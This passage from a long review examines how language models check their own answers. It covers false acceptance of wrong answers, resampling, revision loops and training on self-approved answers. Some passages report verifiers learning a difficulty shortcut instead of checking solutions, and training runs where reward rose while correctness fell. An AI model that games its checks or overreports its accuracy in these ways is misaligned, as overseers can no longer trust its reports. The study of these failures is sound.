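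The counts are small on the harder tests. Each of the larger models accepted 19 of its 23 wrong answers on AIME24, which is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 93%. The tests also differ in ways other than difficulty, and all three models had special training in judging their own solutions. These results therefore count against the idea that every model accepts a much larger share of its wrong answers on harder problems, but a moderate rise could go undetected.

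Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a separate verifier and had it judge 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, with repeated checks and a majority vote. They compared its errors on each problem with the problem's solve rate and found that problems that were hard to solve did not necessarily have solutions that were hard to check. For example, the verifier misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to a problem that the generator solved 67% of the time. That figure combines false acceptances with false rejections. About 21 of the solutions were wrong, so the verifier could have accepted anywhere from none to 17 of them.

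Other studies address related questions. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also groups problems by difficulty, but it reports the accuracy of the answers a verifier helps to select, not the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the medical audit by Jin and colleagues, settings where the verifier made more mistakes showed a stronger lean towards false acceptance over false rejection. The false acceptance rate itself also rose in those settings, but that rise could have been due to chance (p = 0.116).

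A more direct test would group one model's own errors by how often that model solves each problem, then report the false acceptance rate for each group. It would need many problems at each solve rate, especially easy problems, because the model makes few errors on them.

### Whether verifiers adjust to difficulty

A verifier could become stricter on hard problems, which would limit the rise in the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Models become less confident as questions get harder, but usually not by enough.

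In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables, so they could vary difficulty without changing the type of question. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident on easier versions.

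Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. The researchers measured the effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does when problems get harder, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others.

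A model can be overconfident on hard questions without having a high false acceptance rate. For example, a confidence of 34% is far too high for an answer with a 9.6% chance of being right, but a verifier with a 50% cut-off would still reject it.

Models may also misjudge which problems are hard for them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study based on a graduate economics exam, models recognized the very hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest had little relation to how often they succeeded. A verifier that relied on such ratings would become stricter on the hardest tasks but adjust its strictness poorly on the others.

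Shi and Jin warn that a verifier may learn to judge the difficulty of a problem instead of checking the solution if its training data includes easy problems with only right solutions and hard problems with only wrong ones. When they removed both kinds of problem from the data, the verifier they trained was more accurate than one trained on everything.

A verifier that uses this shortcut can still have good overall acceptance rates. Suppose it accepts every answer to easy problems and rejects every answer to hard ones, and it is given 100 answers of each kind, with 90 right on the easy problems and 10 right on the hard ones. It accepts 90% of all the right answers and only 10% of all the wrong ones, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group. Its false acceptance rate is 100% on the easy problems and 0% on the hard ones.

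## Can a model check answers to problems it cannot solve?

A model can sometimes catch a wrong answer to a problem that it cannot solve. This is most likely when testing the answer is much easier than solving the problem, or when the model can recognise a fact that it cannot recall. Otherwise, it usually judges answers to the problem poorly.

### Answers that carry their own test

Here is a small 3SAT puzzle with four true-or-false values, A to D, and four conditions to satisfy.

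1. A is true, or B is true, or C is true.
2. A is false, or B is true, or D is true.
3. B is false, or C is true, or D is false.
4. A is false, or C is false, or D is true.

Suppose a model proposes that A and C are true and B and D are false. This violates condition 2, so a verifier can show that the answer is wrong without knowing a right one. If the model proposes that all four are true, every condition holds and the answer is right.

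Thirty values have more than a billion possible combinations, and no known method stays fast on every such puzzle as the puzzles grow. But checking a proposed answer against 120 conditions takes at most 360 lookups.

Factorisation, Sudoku and many integrals have similar tests. A model that proposes (x − 1)eˣ as an integral of xeˣ can check it by differentiating, which gives eˣ + (x − 1)eˣ, or xeˣ. *RLVE* (2025) trains models on problems like this, which are easier to check than to solve. A program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the result to integrate. The program can grade the answer without integrating anything, because it already has the original function.

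A reliable test makes a low solve rate much less of an obstacle. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts include at least one right answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 300 attempts will include at least one right answer 95% of the time, and a perfect test would find it. A majority vote would probably miss it, because some plausible wrong answer is likely to come up more often. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference between the perfect test and the majority vote as the sign that a model can produce solutions it cannot identify.

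### When checking means solving again

Suppose a model multiplies two four-by-four matrices and gets 13 in the top left corner. If the first row of the first matrix is (2, 1, 3, 0) and the first column of the second is (1, 4, 2, 5), the entry should be 2 + 4 + 6 + 0, or 12. The obvious way to find the mistake is to recalculate the entry. Checking all 16 entries this way takes 64 multiplications, as many as it took to calculate them in the first place.

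Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut for checking the product of large matrices, although Lu and colleagues write that no such shortcut exists for matrix products. To check whether AB = C, it picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so checking with ten random columns misses an error less than once in 1,000 tries. For matrices with n rows and columns, each comparison takes at most about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes n³. One comparison therefore takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion when n is 1,000, but 48 instead of 64 when n is 4.

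There can also be a quick test for one answer to a question but not for another. If a model says that no values satisfy a 3SAT puzzle, it gives no values to try, and nobody knows a quick test for such claims in general. A recalled fact, such as the date of a battle, usually can't be checked by trying it out either.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain by filtering their own answers. They call this the generation-verification gap:

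gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering.

They also calculate a relative gap by dividing the gap by the room for improvement, which is 1 minus the accuracy before filtering. If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25%.

The gap resembles the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues use, but the gap's definition applies the filter to each question separately. A verifier can therefore have a large verifier gain and a gap of zero if it accepts most answers to easy questions and few answers to hard ones, but is no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one to the same question.

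Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question and collecting one verdict on each. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all methods of checking, although they solved some of the problems. When the models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the plain gap showed no such trend.

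Having a test for an answer is different from being able to use it. The table shows this with results for Qwen2 models on two other tasks, four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and factual questions from Natural Questions. The gaps for the factual questions come from a check that uses the probability of the word "Correct", with the better of two cut-offs.

| Model size | Sudoku solved | Sudoku gap | Factual questions answered | Factual gap |
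|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

Checking a four-by-four Sudoku grid means looking at four rows, four columns and four boxes. Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the two smaller models. A simple test is therefore not enough if the model can't carry it out reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that models see a lot of checked mathematics in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

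On factual questions, no model gained as much as one point. Song and colleagues conclude that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. But a model could recognise that it doesn't know an answer and still have a gap of zero, because the gap measures whether it can choose between its own answers to one question. When Simhi and colleagues asked each factual question six times, the models were almost always right every time or wrong every time, so a filter would have little to choose from. The small gains are therefore compatible with evidence that models can detect some of their factual errors, such as Gemma's rejection of about a third of its wrong trivia answers.

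These models are old, and all were base models. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models, which often check their work while solving a problem, gain very little from self-verification, so the upward trend with scale has not simply continued.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They then tested whether each model could state the facts, confirm them, and reject false versions. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than verification.

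Training data for commercial models is secret, so Davidson and colleagues compared topics that people write about a lot with topics they write about less. They used stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort stated the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

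Some of this success must come from games whose scores the model could not recall. Out of 100 games, it failed to state the correct score for 50. Even if it judged the other 50 perfectly, it must have accepted the right score for at least 30 of the games it got wrong (60%) and a false score for at most 12 (24%). The underlying rates have margins of error of five to seven points, but this is clearly better than guessing.

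The result applies to topics with a moderate amount of coverage. The models could neither recall nor verify facts with too little coverage, such as most lottery numbers, and could do both when coverage was plentiful. The researchers also supplied the false scores, and a model is likely to find its own wrong answer more plausible than someone else's. So the experiment shows that a model can check facts it can't recall, but not that it would catch its own errors equally often.

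Outdated facts were harder to reject. When Davidson and colleagues trained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both as correct. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the weekly American music chart. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given rank if it held that rank the week before or after.

More reasoning left overall verification performance about the same, but made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. The smallest GPT-5.4 model declined to answer most questions on the less familiar topics, which was sensible given how rarely it was right, but it did not similarly decline when asked to verify an answer.

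### Grading with and without the right answer

A model's ability to solve a question matters more when the answer has to be worked out. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance. Three human analysts marked each answer as right or wrong. Five of the models then graded the answers, and the researchers separated the questions each grading model had itself answered correctly from those it had not.

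They measured agreement with the humans by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.46 means that the verifier and the humans agree 73% of the time, and 0.16 means 58%. The table gives figures from the paper's 2026 revision.

| Verifier | Solved the question: no reference | Solved the question: human reference | Failed the question: no reference | Failed the question: own answer as reference | Failed the question: human reference |
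|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the verifiers did little better than chance on questions they had failed, mainly because they lacked the right answer. Those questions are also harder, and answers to them could be harder to grade for other reasons, but a human-written reference raised agreement on them to between 0.56 and 0.81, about the same as on the questions the verifiers had solved.

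A model can check an answer by first solving the problem itself and using its own solution as the reference. On questions the verifiers had failed, this helped two of them somewhat and made almost no difference to the other three. Taken together, the verifiers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference or used their own solution as the reference.

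Giving a verifier an incorrect reference answer can be worse than giving it none. Krumdick and colleagues found that incorrect references led verifiers to reject many correct answers, whereas reference answers to unrelated questions did not. Occasionally a verifier identified the reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly. References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones if people had confirmed that they were correct.

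In MT-Bench, a widely used test for chatbots, the reference answers GPT-4 wrote were wrong or inconsistent for 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3.

### Stronger models on Olympiad problems

*Hard2Verify* tests much stronger models on problems near the limit of their ability. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error, and counted a solution as right only if every step was right. They found 58% of the steps right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions.

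Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. For most problems, the share of steps it judged correctly (the verification rate) was higher than the share it had written correctly (the paper's "solve rate"). According to the paper, this suggests that verifying is easier than solving.

The comparison sets a low bar, though, because a verifier that accepted every step would have a verification rate equal to the solve rate. A verifier scores higher if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. If a solution has six right steps and four wrong ones, a verifier that rejects only one wrong step has a verification rate of 70% against a solve rate of 60%, even though it accepted the other three errors.

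GPT-5 and Gemini each rejected 79% of the wrong steps across all 200 solutions, and Claude rejected 44%. Many weaker models accepted almost every step. The 23 general-purpose language models tested ranked in roughly the same order at checking steps as at solving hard mathematics, so checking at this level may require some solving ability.

Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's. Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, so its weakness on its own work is not good evidence that models have more trouble catching errors because they are their own. Gemini also accepted more of its own correct steps (93%) than of GPT-5's (85%), which could be because it is somewhat lenient towards its own writing or because the two models write differently.

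More reasoning helped here, unlike in the tests of factual recall. When the open model gpt-oss-120B went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 61 to 75. The score balances accepting right steps with rejecting wrong ones. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks made almost no difference.

### How one wrong step gets through

If a 20-step solution contains one wrong step, a verifier that accepts every step judges 95% of them correctly but approves an invalid solution. The share of steps that a verifier judges correctly is therefore a poor guide to which solutions it will pass. The table shows step-level and solution-level results for some of the verifiers in *Hard2Verify*, calculated from the paper's published rates.

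| Verifier | Step verdicts that were right | Wrong steps accepted | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 56% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 86% | 80% |
| A verifier that accepts everything | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Claude judged three quarters of the steps correctly but still passed 41% of the flawed solutions, which had about five wrong steps each on average. If it had a 44% chance of catching each wrong step, independently of the others, it would have passed a solution with five wrong steps only about 6% of the time.

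Some flawed solutions had fewer wrong steps, which explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that later steps often follow correctly from the first error, so a verifier that accepts that error has few further mistakes to detect.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini concluded that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point. For example, x² and 2x both equal 4 when x is 2, but they are different polynomials. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap. If the polynomials were identical, the reasoning that followed could be sound.

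A verifier can reject a flawed solution without finding where it goes wrong. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it marked as wrong was the first actual error in only 107 of them.

### Most open problems have no quick test

Researchers who want to test AI systems on unsolved mathematics need a way to grade answers when nobody knows the correct one. One solution is to choose problems that ask for an object a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this restriction excludes most research mathematics, because the great majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement.

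Checking individual answers is different from checking a proof. According to the Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top for every whole number n above 2. For n = 5, one answer is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20, and anyone can confirm that it adds up to 4/5. A verifier could check answers for a billion values of n and the conjecture would still be open, because it covers every n. A proof needs a general argument, and checking it means judging whether that argument holds.

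Problems that ask for an object also have weaknesses. A program can confirm that a proposed object works, but it has nothing to confirm if no such object exists. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, one such test, estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. Some checking programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof, and the programs can contain mistakes. In July 2026, the test dropped two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

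Refuting a claim can also require a general proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom selected. One was that, however strict a particular limit on certain graphs is, some of them still need infinitely many colours. The model refuted it by proving that three colours are enough for all of them when the limit is strict enough, which no single graph could have shown. Adamczewski and Bloom required a formal proof that a program could check, so they could accept the result without relying on any model's judgment.

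## What happens when the model's own verdict decides what is kept?

Most answers can't be checked by a program, so developers often let the model's own verdict decide which answer to return, when to stop revising, or which answers to use for training. Accepting false answers limits what extra sampling can achieve, ends revision too early, and can teach the model its own mistakes during training.

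### Resampling until an answer passes

Suppose a generator solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each attempt has an 18% chance of producing a right answer that passes, a 24% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, and a 58% chance of being rejected. The odds are the same after every rejection, so the first answer to pass is right with probability 18/42, or 43%, however many attempts it takes.

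With at most k attempts, the system returns a right answer with probability

(sT/a) × [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ], where a = sT + (1 − s)F

is the chance that an attempt passes. In the example, this probability is 18% with one attempt, 34% with three and 43% with ten, and more attempts add almost nothing. If the verifier accepted no wrong answers, it would be 86% with ten attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if only 60% of a weak model's accepted answers are right, it can never match a model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt. They tested this on short programming tasks, using each task's standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to find out which passing programs worked. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. One faulty program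 was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

In this study, passing programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. This is compatible with the evidence that verifiers accept a larger share of stronger models' errors. Weaker models make more errors, so a larger share of their accepted answers can be wrong even if the verifier catches a larger share of their errors.

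Resampling gets riskier when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the generator solves each of 500 problems on 90% of attempts and each of another 500 on 5%, and the verifier is the same as before.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | False share of returned answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428 | 158 | 27% | 270 |
| 2 | 507 | 255 | 33% | 252 |
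| 5 | 541 | 391 | 42% | 150 |
| 10 | 549 | 442 | 45% | 107 |

Most easy problems get an accepted answer on the first attempt. Later attempts go mainly to the hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. Going from two attempts to five adds 34 right answers and 136 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after one attempt, and if it does four times as much harm, it is best not to use the system.

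Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. The share of wrong programs rose quickly with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for Code Llama, and they could not explain the difference.

The mix of problems also affects verifier gain, which can overstate the improvement from unlimited resampling. In the example, 73% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, but if the system resamples until every problem has an accepted answer, only 55% of the accepted answers are right.

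### Choosing among eight samples

Another approach is to generate a fixed number of answers and have the model choose the best. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a large enough set of answers usually contains a correct one, and that the hard part is picking it out.

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested GPT-5.4-mini on 86 AIME problems, with eight samples per problem. The model produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a right answer on only 36 (41.9%), so it missed an available right answer on 11 of the 47.

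Jain also reports that, by choosing among their own answers, GPT-5.4-mini achieved 36% of the possible improvement and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. For GPT-5.4-mini, this implies a starting accuracy of about 35%, so choosing added about seven of a possible 20 percentage points.

Jain concludes that the gap widens as models get better at generating answers, because the stronger of the two models had the larger gap. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend. The results for outside verifiers are also weak evidence. A stronger verifier from another family improved selection by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems).

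The size of the gap probably also depends on how the model chooses. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) has a model compare its answers two at a time on several aspects of quality. On harder tests, this method selected better answers than majority voting. It also worked better than asking the same model for separate yes-or-no verdicts. On AIME, where the tested models were already accurate, majority voting remained competitive.

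*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that models sometimes reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Accuracy was therefore lower under manual checks than under automatic grading, and generating more samples did not close the gap.

### How an approved error ends a revision

In a typical revision loop, a model writes a draft, checks it, and revises it if the check fails. The loop ends when the model accepts a draft. If the model accepts a wrong draft, the error stays, even if another revision would have fixed it.

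Suppose the verifier accepts a share F of wrong drafts in each round, and revising a wrong draft produces a right one with probability r. If right drafts always pass and the number of rounds is unlimited, a wrong first draft leads to a right final answer with probability

(1 − F)r / [F + (1 − F)r].

If a revision has a 30% chance of correcting a rejected wrong draft, the loop eventually fixes 55% of wrong drafts when the verifier accepts 20% of them at each check, but only 17% when it accepts 60%. If the verifier never accepted a wrong draft, the loop would eventually fix every error. These figures treat each check as independent, so they are too optimistic about errors that the model keeps repeating and approving.

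In the medical-image audit by Jin and colleagues, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) describes a loop that could run for up to ten steps but stopped once the model judged its own reasoning satisfactory. GPT-4o accepted its first answer in over 85% of cases on every dataset. The paper interprets the small number of steps as a sign of stability, but a model that approved its own errors would also stop early.

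The best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), mainly found the opposite problem, in which models abandoned right answers. The models reviewed their answers, then answered again using their own feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the revisions at the first right answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The answer key kept the model from changing right answers and from stopping at wrong ones.

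How much accuracy fell depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to report serious problems, its accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. When the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model both the repair of wrong answers and the damage to right ones. Let d be the chance that a revision spoils a right answer. If the model revises every answer in every round, the share of right answers moves towards

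r / (r + d).

If each revision corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time (r) and spoils a right one 10% of the time (d), repeated revision moves the share of right answers towards 75%. Compulsory revision would therefore make a set of answers worse if 90% of them were right at the start. The paper's rule is to revise an answer only if its estimated chance of being right is below r/(r + d). In a stress test on school mathematics, final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher with this rule than with five compulsory revisions, and the rule led to an average of 0.72 revisions per problem. The difference was large mostly because the compulsory revisions were so harmful. In the worst case the researchers measured, a revision spoiled a right answer about 94% of the time.

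The acceptance rate can rise while the answers get worse. Suppose the share of right answers falls from 60% to 50% over several rounds, while the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts rises from 30% to 60%. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers throughout, its acceptance rate rises from 66% to 75%. This could happen if revisions remove the visible signs of an error but leave the error itself.

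Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that when Qwen3-8B revised its answers using its own feedback, the scores it gave them rose from round to round but their accuracy hardly changed. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without checking and 2.1% with it. On a somewhat easier set, it was 11.5% without checking and 11.4% with it.

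The researchers then trained a copy of the model to reproduce the feedback the model gave when it could see a reference solution. With this copy as the verifier and no reference solution, accuracy reached 21.0% on the hardest questions and 42.4% on the easier set. The generator was unchanged, so it could have fixed many more of its errors with better checking.

### Reasoning models reviewing their own answers

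Newer models that reason at length before answering do less damage when they revise, but they still fix few of their errors. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics and law. After each turn, the model decided whether to stop or keep revising its response, for up to five turns. A response passed only if it met every item on a checklist.

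| Model | First response | After up to five turns, no feedback | After up to five turns, told which items it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

On average, models stopped refining after three to four turns, although most of their responses still failed. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full checklist without being told which items it had missed, and 75.8% of its final responses passed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make many corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. Part of the improvement must have another cause, because the model also learns from the checklist what the graders want, and it can leave a required point out of a law essay without believing anything false.

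Mathematics problems with a single right answer avoid this complication. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning that eight reasoning models produced after first reaching an answer, and divided it into "reflections", each ending when the model stated an answer again. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

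Many of the confirmed answers were right, so these percentages are not false acceptance rates. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the models' output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they made more errors.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar result for the checks that DeepSeek-R1 makes after giving an answer. These checks corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. In a separate test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after the first wrong answer and prompted the models to identify the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change strategy. This led to more successful corrections, so the models were capable of fixing some of the errors.

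How well a model corrects itself also depends on the kind of error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 20% and made almost no progress after the first round. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix a calculation by repeating it carefully, but it needs a new approach if it set the problem up wrongly.

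### When the verifier also measures the errors

Rajput and colleagues studied a system that uses a verifier to save money. A small model, called the student, answers every question. A verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. The student is also trained on these replacements, so it should need fewer of them over time.

When GPT-4o mini was the verifier for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, its judgments implied that about 3% of the delivered answers in each round were wrong, but the answer key showed that 14% to 32% were wrong. The verifier had already approved most of the delivered answers, so judging them by its standards again would reveal few problems.

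Training made the student worse. Without it, about 13% of delivered answers were wrong. The student had learned from the stronger model's solutions to questions it had failed, and Rajput and colleagues think these hard, unfamiliar examples disrupted its output. False acceptances therefore did not directly cause the decline, but they kept it out of the system's own statistics. The errors were tracked in a single training run and their exact path could differ in another, although the gap between 3% and at least 14% is large.

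The verifier and the student were different models, so this experiment does not measure self-verification. If a model checked its own answers, a bias toward accepting its own errors could add to the hidden errors. The student's size also matters, since GPT-4o mini accepted a larger share of errors from larger students.

A stronger verifier caught more errors but raised the cost. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only 5% of the student's wrong answers. It also rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15% of the right ones. The system then had to use the stronger model on nearly half of the questions.

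Even if training worked, it might not reduce the errors that users see. Suppose a student gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the verifier accepts 60% of these errors. It passes 180 wrong answers and rejects 120, which the stronger model corrects. Training on the corrections may eliminate the 120 rejected errors and save money, but the 180 accepted ones never appear among the corrections. Users still get 180 wrong answers. This gives an error floor of

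initial error rate × false acceptance rate,

or 30% × 60% = 18%. The floor assumes that the verifier keeps missing the same errors and that nothing the student learns from the corrections helps with the others.

No real student model in the study improved, so the researchers tested the floor in a simulation with a simple classifier. The formula predicted that 33.4% of delivered answers would be wrong. Training on corrections lowered this to 24.9%, because some of the learning carried over to errors that the verifier could not detect. Adding the answers that the verifier had accepted to the training data raised the error rate to 29.6%, which erased more than half of the improvement. The verifier's own estimate of the error rate was below 5% in both cases.

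The simulated verifier was designed with a fixed blind spot, so some kind of floor was almost guaranteed. Rajput and colleagues did not train a real student model on accepted answers, and the amounts may be very different for language models.

### Rewarding approved answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier gives each answer a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies on the effects of verifier mistakes and found that the type of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

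Random mistakes mostly slow learning. If the verifier accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, right answers earn an average reward of T and wrong ones earn F. Training compares answers to the same question, so the strength of the signal depends on T − F. With T at 90% and F at 30%, the signal is weaker than with perfect rewards but still favours right answers. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Some models tolerate less, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

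When a model checks its own answers, its false acceptances are often systematic. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time and the right answer 20%. If it checks each answer by solving the question again and looking for a match, it accepts the wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20%. T − F is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training on the accepted answers makes the wrong answer more common. The average of T − F over all questions can still be positive if the model usually gets the others right.

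One reviewed study tested a similar problem by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when the researchers replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. A method for correcting random reward errors did not help, even when they supplied it with the true error rates.

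Some training methods use no answer key and reward whatever answer the model gives most often. This can work well at first. At the start of one experiment, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that few of them matched the most common answer and were rewarded.

That protection can disappear as training makes the model more consistent. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also fail to show the damage. In another study, training lost 21.6% of the problems across three models and gained only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed level or rose.

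A small number of outside checks can prevent much of this. In one study, having a formal proof checker confirm the majority answer gave about the same average accuracy as training with an answer key (35.4% and 35.6%). In another, supplying right answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, checking a random 40% of the answers lowered the error rate only from about 25% to 22%, because most of the checks fell outside the verifier's blind spot.

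Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a common mathematics test by 21.4 points, possibly because the model had already seen the test's problems. So a higher score after training does not prove that the rewards were accurate.

A model's own checks can still be useful in training if they do not determine the reward. Wu and Raghunathan had a model revise its answers using its own feedback during training, but rewarded it only when the final answer matched the answer key. Its accuracy when answering without any checking rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. When the model wrongly approved an answer, it stopped revising too early and received no reward.

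## Which other checks catch what self-checking misses?

Repeating a check usually gives the same verdict, so a better check needs evidence that the first one lacked. Asking the same model a more pointed question adds a little. Using a second model adds new information, but the two models make many of the same mistakes. A test that relies on neither model, such as running a program, adds the most, but only some kinds of answers can be tested this way. Most of these checks also reject some correct answers, which the false acceptance rate does not measure.

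### Turning an answer into a test

When the medical verifiers in Jin and colleagues' audit solved a question again without seeing their first answer, they usually repeated the error. The researchers therefore built MirageCheck, which asks the same model for an observation that could prove the answer wrong. MirageCheck reviews only answers that the model has already accepted.

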